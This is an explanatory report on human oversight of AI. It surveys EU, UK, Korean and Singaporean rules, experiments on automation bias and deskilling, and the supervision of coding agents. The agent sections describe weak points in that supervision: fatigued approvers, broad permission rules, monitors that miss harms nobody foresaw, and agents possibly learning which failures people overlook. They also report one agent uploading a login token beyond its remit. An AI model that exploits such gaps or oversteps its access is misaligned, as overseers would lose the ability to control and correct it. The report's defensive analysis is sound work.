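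The duty is hard to enforce because awareness is a state of mind. The bias itself is almost as hard to prove, since one bad decision could have many causes. Researchers usually detect it by comparing many decisions in an experiment, but recreating an office's working conditions afterwards would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine the training materials or when each decision was made. If the officer confirmed 380 rejections in 20 minutes, she spent about three seconds on each, which an expert would find suspicious even without an experiment.

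Proving bias also requires some idea of what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier use an example in which a provider promises that its system will select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three women and four men:

(3/10) / (4/10) = 0.75

The result misses the provider's target, but selecting one more woman would have raised the ratio to 1, so an overseer could reasonably consider it fair. The provider's target does not bind her. She has to protect the applicants' fundamental rights, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on fixed ratios. If she accepts the ranking, it is hard to show whether she deferred to the machine or made a defensible judgement.

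Naming only this bias could also encourage unwarranted distrust. People sometimes distrust an algorithm even when it is more accurate than they are, and a provider anxious to comply might design its system to encourage them to overrule it. The resulting mistakes would harm the deployer and applicants whom the system had ranked fairly. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this harm to keep decisions in human hands.

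One proposal is for the technical standards on human oversight to refer to current research, for instance through a checklist verified by psychologists. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) places such checklists at the cheap end of a range that extends to full experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist would at least cover workload and training, and an inspector could use it without having to establish what anyone was thinking. It would be less help to a rejected applicant in court, who has to prove what went wrong in a single case.

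### The GDPR's rule on automated decisions

The hotel chain has legal duties even before December 2027. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When the exception is for a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

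The ranking decided the outcome for the 380 applicants whose CVs the officer never opened, and it might still have done so if the officer had glanced at each CV before clicking "reject". The EU's Court of Justice held in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, about a German credit agency, that producing a credit score could itself be an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it when deciding on a loan. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still have made an automated decision under the GDPR. This is possible because the AI Act deals with the design of the system and the choice of overseer, while the court looked at what actually determined the outcome.

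The GDPR approach suits the applicants better because it gives them rights of their own and does not depend on how OpenAI describes its product. A serious weakness is that outsiders can hardly ever prove whether a person really made a decision. The AI Act's logs and documentation could help with this, so the two laws are more useful together than alone.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR's rule when it left the EU but relaxed it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose new provisions took effect in February 2026. An organisation can now make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement in most cases, though restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as information about health. It must tell the people affected, let them comment on and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. A British hotel chain could therefore let an AI assistant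 reject applicants by itself if it offered these safeguards. It would not have to offer them if it could show that a person was meaningfully involved. Whether the safeguards apply therefore depends on what counts as "meaningful", which the government can define further by regulation.

In its report of 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights held that having a person somewhere in the process is not enough. The reviewer must be informed and independent, a standard that an officer who sees the ranking before she opens any CVs would have difficulty meeting. According to Crick, the committee also recommended a risk-based AI bill, prior approval for high-risk systems, an independent oversight body, and legal powers for the AI Security Institute, to which developers would have to submit powerful models for testing. It would ban very powerful systems that risk causing widespread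 and serious harm, including through an ability to evade human control.

None of this is law. Prior approval would also go further than the AI Act, under which most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance. It would catch some badly designed systems before anyone used them, but an approval given in January would be weak evidence about an assistant that its developer updated in March.

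### South Korea and Singapore

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires businesses that develop "high-impact" AI or offer services based on it to arrange for human management and supervision. High-impact areas include hiring and loans. These businesses must also have a plan for explaining results as far as technically possible. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Civil society groups have complained that a company using somebody else's recruitment tool counts as a user and does not have these duties. If so, the gap between designing for oversight and carrying it out is wider in South Korea than in the EU.

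Singapore has no general AI law, but its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for AI agents in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit what an agent can do, require human approval at important points (such as before irreversible actions), and check regularly whether that oversight still works. The last recommendation is more direct than anything in Article 26. The authority can revise the framework without legislation, but an applicant whom an agent wrongly rejects cannot enforce it.

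| Law or guidance | Status in December 2026 | Main requirement for human involvement | What a rejected applicant can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Applies to recruitment from December 2027 | System designed for oversight; competent overseers | Notice, and an explanation of the system's role |
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | No significant decision by automation alone, with exceptions | Human intervention and a chance to contest |
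| UK data protection law | In force | Safeguards if no person was meaningfully involved | Notice, human intervention and a chance to contest |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force, with fines suspended at first | Human supervision by developers and service providers | An explanation, where feasible |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Voluntary | Approval at important points; regular checks | Nothing under the framework |

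### The British proposal to the G20

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

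G20 agreements are usually political promises without legal force. This one could still be useful if it committed governments to something they could verify, such as independent tests of whether people can stop a given system. A bare statement that humans must stay in control would be easy to sign because every country in the table could already claim to comply. The plan may also delay British legislation. According to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* by Business Quarter (2026), Burnham indicated that international principles should come before the AI bill that the parliamentary committee had asked for.

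## How well people detect errors in AI outputs

Human oversight reduces risk only if overseers can tell wrong outputs from right ones. A claims manager at an insurer may have all the training, authority and support that the AI Act requires and still approve an AI-drafted letter that refuses a valid claim. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes studying this ability with signal detection theory, a method for analysing judgements people make from imperfect evidence, such as whether a medical test shows a disease.

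A simple accuracy score combines how well people can distinguish two situations with how much evidence they want before they respond, as the encyclopedia OECS explains. One manager may miss errors because they don't know the insurer's policy. Another may know the policy well but hesitate to send letters back. Training could help the first manager, while the second may only need a boss who welcomes objections.

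### Hits, false alarms and readiness to object

Suppose the insurer's assistant drafts 1,000 letters, of which 20 are wrong, and the manager reads them all. The hit rate is the share of wrong letters that the manager flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct letters that the manager flags. With a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the manager catches 14 errors (0.70 × 20) and flags 98 correct letters (0.10 × 980). Only one flagged letter in eight contains an error, and six wrong letters still reach customers.

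*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formulas for sensitivity, *d′*, and for the reviewer's threshold, *c*:

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

*H* is the hit rate and *F* the false-alarm rate. The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. Since z(70%) is about 0.52 and z(10%) about −1.28, the manager's sensitivity is 1.81. Guessing would give a sensitivity of zero. The threshold is 0.38, and a positive threshold means the manager leans towards letting letters pass.

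If colleagues complain about the 98 needless queries, the manager might become more cautious and flag only 2% of the correct letters. The manager's knowledge wouldn't have changed, so *d′* would still be 1.81. z(*H*) would be 1.81 − 2.05, or about −0.25, which corresponds to a hit rate of 40%. The manager would then catch about eight errors instead of 14 and wrongly flag about 20 letters instead of 98. Pressure to object more often would raise both numbers. To catch more errors without more false alarms, the manager needs greater sensitivity, which might come from better information or more time per letter.

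Langer and colleagues apply the same analysis to unfair outputs, although somebody must first choose a standard of fairness.

### Why rare errors get through

The best threshold depends on how common errors are and on what each kind of mistake costs. In simplified form, the rule in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* is

β = (share correct ÷ share wrong) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

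The manager should object only if the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong letter as from a correct one. If 2% of letters are wrong, and missing a wrong letter is as bad as objecting to a correct one, β is 98 ÷ 2, or 49. The table shows how a manager with a sensitivity of 1.81 would perform by following this rule if the two mistakes were equally bad.

| Share of letters that are wrong | β | Errors caught per 1,000 letters | Correct letters flagged | Errors that reach customers |
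|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 408 of 500 | 92 | 92 |
| 20% | 4 | 111 of 200 | 38 | 89 |
| 2% | 49 | 2 of 20 | 1 | 18 |

The manager in the last row catches only a tenth of the errors, but is not lazy or incompetent. When nearly all letters are correct, most faint signs of trouble come from correct letters, so ignoring those signs saves more work than it creates. Few people would calculate a threshold, but experience can also lead them to ignore faint signs, because an odd sentence looks harmless after a hundred correct letters in a row.

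A more accurate assistant therefore makes the manager less useful, although customers still receive fewer wrong letters. This can change depending on how much harm a missed error does compared with a needless query. If a missed error does about six times as much harm, the best choice is to catch eight of the 20 errors, like the cautious manager above. Catching 14 makes sense if it does about 25 times as much. To catch 14, an insurer has to accept 98 needless queries for every 1,000 letters and give its staff time to deal with them.

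### Experiments with prediction tools

Much of the evidence on overseers comes from narrow prediction tools, which answer one kind of question with a score or a recommendation. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct such a tool if it discriminated. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in personnel or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were members of the public who had earlier done sums against the clock or played a game in which they could repay borrowed money. Participants earned more if an applicant they chose had performed well.

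A third of the participants decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest used a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

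Participants followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally often. Those who decided alone favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, while the generic AI reversed it and led to discrimination against Italians. When the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard an algorithm's advice, not automation bias.

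The participants were willing to object to the advice, but their objections had little to do with whether it was fair. A duty to make overseers aware of automation bias would not have addressed this problem. In later interviews, 13 participants described themselves as representatives of their employer and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends also showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

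In an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), radiologists often followed wrong suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The 27 radiologists were reading mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. Inexperienced readers gave the right assessment 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct, and 19.8% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

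People may rely on a tool more when they have little basis for a judgment of their own. Participants in the recruitment study had opinions about whom to hire, whereas a novice radiologist may be unsure what a shadow means. A claims manager could be in either position, depending on how well they know the policy, so an insurer could not apply the figures from either experiment to its own staff.

### Experiments with language models

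General-purpose systems are harder to review in some ways. Mitchell and colleagues point out that long texts and computer code often have no single correct answer to check against. They also cite research in which people took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy. A reviewer may therefore trust an incorrect refusal letter from ChatGPT because it is well written, a risk that doesn't arise with a prediction tool's score.

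*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

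The physicians who received only correct AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received errors in three cases scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If those three cases account for the whole difference, scores on them fell by about 28 points. Using the AI was voluntary, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants used it.

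Training did not protect the physicians in this trial, but the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none or how much the training helped. Half of the recommendations also contained errors, which is far more than most offices would tolerate. If frequent errors make people more suspicious, as the table above suggests, physicians who rarely see an error might catch an even smaller share of them.

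The effect of AI suggestions also depends on the reviewer's experience. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* compares physicians' diagnoses of rare blood diseases with and without a model's suggestions. The suggestions significantly improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of the benefit, and letting the model analyse the case further did not restore it.

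Programmers can run a program to see whether it works, but they don't always choose a test that would reveal the error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent whose work sometimes contained defects that caused no visible failure. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs without producing the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task, even though they found defects much more often on some tasks than on others. An employer therefore could not have relied on their honest assurance that they had checked the code.

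These experiments are good evidence that capable people miss errors, but weak evidence of how many they miss at work, because they leave out much of what ordinary work involves. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. A physician with a real patient can ask another question or order a test, and has more reason to be careful, but may also have less time because the waiting room is full.

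### Green's criticism of oversight rules

In a 2022 article, Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some prohibited fully automated decisions, while others required meaningful human involvement or stressed that officials could depart from an algorithm's advice. Green concluded that the policies relied on abilities that people mostly lack. In experiments, officials could not reliably judge the quality of an algorithm's advice or override it in the right cases.

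This led Green to a more serious objection, that oversight rules can legitimise bad systems. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm and answer its critics by pointing to the official who reviews the results. If something goes wrong, the official takes the blame. Green wanted the agency to bear the burden of proof instead. Before using an algorithm, it would have to justify doing so and present evidence that its form of oversight works, and the public could review both.

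Regulators have since adopted some of this reasoning. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), states that adding a person does not in itself improve outcomes and should not be a way to deflect accountability. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* illustrates the worry about legitimacy with two imaginary hospitals that use the same AI to plan treatment, but only one has doctors review the plans. Most patients would probably prefer that hospital, whether or not its doctors ever catch a mistake.

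Green's evidence came largely from narrow tools, such as scores that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the trial in Pakistan suggests that his first point also holds for language models. His claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because a researcher would have to show that an agency would have rejected or repaired a system without a human reviewer. But his demand for evidence does not depend on that claim. An insurer that relies on its claims manager to catch wrong refusals should be able to say how many the manager catches.

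### When people and AI do better together

One reply to Green is that some combinations of people and AI work well. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. Combinations tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. The losses were mainly in tasks that required a decision, while results were more promising in tasks that involved creating something.

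Most of those experiments were done before language models were widely used, but the first randomised trials with GPT-4 showed a similar pattern. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

More recent work suggests that results depend on how people and the AI work together as well as on the model. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues used the same cases and scoring as the earlier trial with 70 American clinicians. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case separately from the clinician, list where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticise both views. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources and 82% to 85% with this system, still below the AI's average of 87% on its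 own. Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the earlier trial to the system's design, since the AI alone had done about as well in both trials.

The firmest evidence of success comes from narrow tools. A Swedish trial with 105,934 women compared AI-supported mammogram readings with the standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that the AI-supported readings found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. The trial also followed these real patients and found that cancers appeared between screenings no more often with AI. But reading a mammogram means answering a well-defined question, so the result provides little evidence about letters in which any sentence could be wrong.

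In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), the person does not review the AI's answer at all. A person and an AI judge the same case separately, and a second person decides if they disagree. If each person is right with probability *p* and the AI with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, the chance of a correct result on a yes-or-no question is

*pa* + *p*(1 − *a*)*p* + (1 − *p*)*ap*

If people and the AI are each right 80% of the time, the combined answer is right 89.6% of the time, and a second person has to decide the 32% of cases where the first person and the AI disagree. If people are right 75% of the time and the AI 90%, the combined answer is right 90% of the time, no better than the AI alone. The method works best when people and the AI are about equally accurate. The gain shrinks if their errors are not independent.

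An average also doesn't show whether overseers catch the most harmful errors, which is what an organisation most wants from them, and none of these experiments measured this. A claims manager who makes the letters slightly less accurate overall might still be worth having if they catch the one refusal that would leave a family without a home.

### How much training and better design help

A physician who sees the AI's answer early may anchor on it, so designers often suggest that people record their own judgement first. Other designers add warnings to the screen. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark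 and a numerical rating with a traffic light for each recommendation.

| Measure | Type of AI | Compared with | Gain in score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician judges first, then sees the AI's analysis (Everett and colleagues) | Language model | Conventional resources | 6.8 points | 4.0 to 9.6 |
| Clinician sees the AI's analysis first (Everett and colleagues) | Language model | Conventional resources | 9.9 points | 4.7 to 15 |
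| Accuracy figure and traffic light (the 2026 trial) | Language model | The same advice without them | 7.6 points | 1.4 to 13.9 |

Clinicians who recorded their own judgement first and those who saw the AI's view first did not differ significantly overall, although the trial was too small to detect a difference of less than about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's view first scored 8.9 points higher. Those who judged first improved their decisions in 36% of cases after seeing the AI's analysis and made them worse in 8%. Some of this gain may come from considering each case twice, because their first answers served as the baseline.

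Having the clinician judge first also caused a problem, because the system received the clinician's answer before producing its own. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An AI that agrees so readily is a poor second opinion. A separate first judgement is more useful if the AI doesn't receive it until it has produced its own.

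The traffic light produced a worthwhile measured gain, but the true gain could be anywhere from negligible to large. Three other language models supplied the ratings, so if they shared ChatGPT's mistake, the light could be green for a wrong answer and make the physician more confident in it. The colours do give reviewers a reason to check some cases more closely than others, which reviewers in the experiments above lacked.

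Good design also depends on whether the AI is more accurate than the people reviewing it. *Beyond AI advice* finds that reviewers do best with no general tendency to accept or reject advice when they and the AI are about equally accurate, and do better by accepting more advice when the AI is more accurate. Interface design can change this tendency without anyone noticing. According to *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), two designs can lead to equally accurate decisions even though one changes how much evidence people require. Systems that helped people examine hypotheses kept that threshold about the same as without AI. An insurer that compared only accuracy would miss this difference, which could matter when the AI makes an unusual mistake.

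The benefit of training alone is unclear. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests that AI may help physicians more if they learn about its strengths and limits. But another trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, enrolled 60 physicians, all of them trained, so it could not isolate the effect of training. To do so, an experiment would need to give the same flawed advice to trained and untrained physicians.

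### Do overseers lose their skills?

Any gain from a better screen could disappear if its users become worse at the underlying work. In 1983, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation", in which automation deprives operators of the practice they need to step in when it fails.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI tools mark suspicious areas on the screen. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. Nineteen experienced doctors performed 1,443 colonoscopies without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction and the three months after. They found an adenoma in 28.4% of the colonoscopies done before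 and 22.4% of those done after.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested the question prospectively in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres, so their figures are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

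| Group | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | Not part of the comparison | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In Norway, AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither the inexperienced nor the experienced doctors had significantly different results after AI was withdrawn than before it was introduced.

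The Polish result may partly reflect different patients. Zhou notes that the groups differed in sex and use of sedation, that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, and that it is unclear how all the patients came to have an examination without AI. The number of advanced growths per examination did not change. However, the Norwegian trial doesn't rule out skill loss, because its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* interprets another study, by Okumura and colleagues, as a sign that doctors learn from the AI.

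These studies cover months and concern a narrow tool that marks spots for a doctor who still does the whole examination. A general-purpose assistant can take over far more. A claims manager who stops writing letters also stops looking up the policy and weighing the evidence, which are skills a reviewer needs. Skill loss is therefore more plausible in such work than in colonoscopy, but the colonoscopy figures can't show how fast it would happen.

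The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* proposes that organisations require staff to work regularly without AI, as airlines require pilots to fly without the autopilot. The insurer could have its manager decide a few claims from scratch every week before seeing the assistant's version. This would take up some of the time the assistant saves, but it would reveal differences between the manager's decisions and the assistant's that the manager would seldom notice by reading finished letters.

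## Oversight of AI agents that act faster than people can review

Even a claims manager who stays in practice can read only a limited number of letters a day. An AI agent may take thousands of steps in that time, most of which never appear in a document that anyone would read. Suppose a travel agency has one engineer overseeing a coding agent that maintains its booking website. The agent takes 2,000 actions in a working day as it reads files, edits code, runs tests and updates the database.

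### Reading everything, or a sample

If the engineer spends 30 seconds on each action, reading them all takes

2,000 × 30 seconds = 60,000 seconds ≈ 16.7 hours

To finish in eight hours without a break, the engineer would have to review each action in about 14 seconds. Even 30 seconds is an optimistic estimate of how long each review would take. Mitchell and colleagues say an overseer would have to follow the agent's written reasoning, the tools it selects, the details it passes to them, its changes of plan and its exchanges with other agents. It may be impossible to establish why the agent chose one tool over another.

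Reading only the finished code would take less time, but perhaps still too much. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, warn that the volume of AI-written code quickly exceeds what people can check thoroughly. Finished code also doesn't show some of the agent's worst mistakes. If the agent copied customers' passport numbers to an outside website while looking for a bug, the repaired code would still look normal.

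The engineer could read a random sample instead. Suppose the agent takes ten bad actions in a day, and the engineer reads 5% of all actions and recognises 70% of the bad ones among them. The chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.70)^10 ≈ 30%

| Share of actions read | Reading time per day | Chance of catching at least one of ten bad actions | Chance of catching the bad action if there is only one |
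|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 minutes | 30% | 3.5% |
| 20% | 3 hours 20 minutes | 78% | 14% |
| 37% | 6 hours 10 minutes | 95% | 26% |
| 100% | 16 hours 40 minutes | Over 99.9% | 70% |

Sampling works reasonably well for a fault that keeps recurring. If the agent took ten bad actions every day, a 5% sample would have an 83% chance of revealing at least one within five days. Sampling is nearly useless against a single disaster. In every row, the engineer finds the mistake only after the agent has made it.

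### Why people stop reading approval requests

Requiring approval before an agent acts can prevent mistakes, but it repeatedly interrupts people with requests to review. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to request users' approval before running commands or changing files. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

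Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. The contrast with plans is better evidence of how carefully they review. When Claude Code presented a plan for a whole piece of work, users rejected it 39% of the time. Some probably just preferred a different design, but they must at least have read the plan.

Anthropic also tested attention directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study and did not tell them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did no damage. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

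The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so an engineer responsible for a live website might do better. But low stakes do not easily explain the decline within a session, since the stakes were equally low at the start. If the travel agency's engineer recognised only 13.6% of bad actions in the 5% sample, the chance of catching at least one of the ten bad actions would fall from 30% to about 7%.

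Many users avoid approval requests. In June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff. A "sizable minority" let its coding agent, Codex, run any command that began with "python", which allows the agent to run almost any program it writes. A company that requires approval for everything may therefore end up with less protection than one that rarely asks for it.

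### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

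Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. That may be right, but the interruptions are weak evidence of careful watching. Users who approve every step can object by refusing one. Once the agent stops asking, they have to interrupt it instead, so interruptions would rise even if people paid no more attention. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes, more sceptically, that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often.

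The agent can also ask for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. This is useful when a request is vague, but not when the agent misunderstands the request and sees no reason to ask.

People also supervise agents less on harder tasks. Among businesses that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the AI that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

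### Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's argument

Anthropic describes users who adapt, but Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer" because long use of agents weakens the attention, understanding and skill that oversight requires.

Reviewers start to become less careful when most requests are harmless, because they decide by habit and seldom switch back to careful thought in the middle of a task. They also adopt shortcuts. In one study cited by Mitchell and colleagues, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Reviewers also lose practice, as Bainbridge predicted in "Ironies of Automation."

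Training could further weaken human review of AI agents. Developers often use people's approval as evidence that an agent did well. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training on their decisions will favour confident summaries and simplified plans, even if no developer intends this. Later overseers will then examine the agent's work even less. An agent might also learn which failures people rarely notice, so that more of its mistakes go undetected.

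The evidence for these steps is uneven. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim that people lose attention within a session. It is less certain that they lose skill over months, because the results from colonoscopy are mixed. Mitchell and colleagues call the training loop "potential" and cite no experiment that demonstrates all of it.

### Pauses, displays, rotation and practice

Their remedies involve both the developers of agents and the organisations that use them. Developers can build in pauses. For instance, before the agent changed the structure of the bookings database, the engineer would have to write down what they expected the change to do, or answer a question such as what assumption their approval rests on. Better displays would show a finished piece of work as a whole and mark the changes, so that the engineer could judge related actions together. Software would first check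 whatever doesn't need human judgement.

Employers would enforce breaks, split long tasks into shifts, and rotate people between overseeing the agent and doing other work. Engineers would regularly write code without the agent. Employers should also not judge overseers by how much the agent produces, or appoint overseers who gain from approving its work.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking overseers too. If the time an engineer spends on each request keeps falling while the approval rate stays the same, the engineer has probably stopped reading them. Mitchell and colleagues admit that this is workplace surveillance and that an employer could misuse the data. The measure would also lose its value once people knew about it, because anyone can leave a request open for a minute before clicking.

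Pauses are practical only when there are few decisions, so the travel agency would have to reduce the number of requests first. Users may also resist pauses. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people like systems less when the systems discourage overreliance on AI, which gives companies a commercial reason to leave the pauses out.

Some people expect users to adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that agents take actions, whereas search engines return pages for a person to judge, and that agents' abilities change faster than people's habits. Anthropic's usage data suggest that people do adapt, but partly by no longer approving each action.

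Another popular proposal, which Mitchell and colleagues also support, is to give overseers better explanations and fuller logs. But reading an explanation takes attention the overseer no longer has, and the explanation may be wrong. No display can offset the fatigue of a ten-hour shift, either.

A more ambitious objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as developers get better at making AI do what people intend. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, and that training on people's preferences cannot produce it if people prefer fluent, agreeable answers to ones that make them think. This is a good reason to keep oversight, but a weaker reason to have a person do all of it, since another AI system may be better at noticing a dangerous command.

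### Why stop buttons and rollback can fail

An engineer who does not approve each action may still try to stop the agent when something goes wrong. If the agent takes 2,000 actions in eight hours, it will take about 42 in the ten minutes the engineer might need to notice a problem and react. An automatic trigger is much faster, but someone has to foresee what should set it off. For example, a rule that stops the agent if it deletes more than 100 bookings will not stop it from moving every departure to the wrong day.

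Huxiu's *从管模型到管行为* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article from the Brookings Institution, also argues that controls operating while an agent is running can intercept known violations but depend on rules set in advance, and that an agent can do unexpected harm without exceeding its permissions. Some triggers require less foresight. Claude Code's automated check returns control to the user after it has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session, whatever those actions were. However, it counts only the actions it recognised as dangerous.

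To stop an agent, someone must also notice that it needs to be stopped. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. In AISI's July incident, detection took three days, while the shutdown took about an hour.

Rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, works well for code because version control tools keep every saved version. It works much less well for anything that leaves the agent's own workspace. In one incident Anthropic recorded internally, an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to a shared computing cluster. The engineer can cancel the token but cannot undo anything somebody has already done with it.

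Reversing one mistake can also cause another, and an action that is easy to reverse at first may become permanent within hours. If the travel agency restores last night's database, it recovers the bookings that the agent deleted but loses those that customers made this morning. If the agent has emailed passengers the wrong departure time, a correction helps only those who read it before leaving for the airport.

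### AI systems that screen an agent's actions

Developers increasingly use one AI system to check another. The checking system compares a proposed action with the user's instructions and the company's rules, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. Claude Code's version, called auto mode, became the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026.

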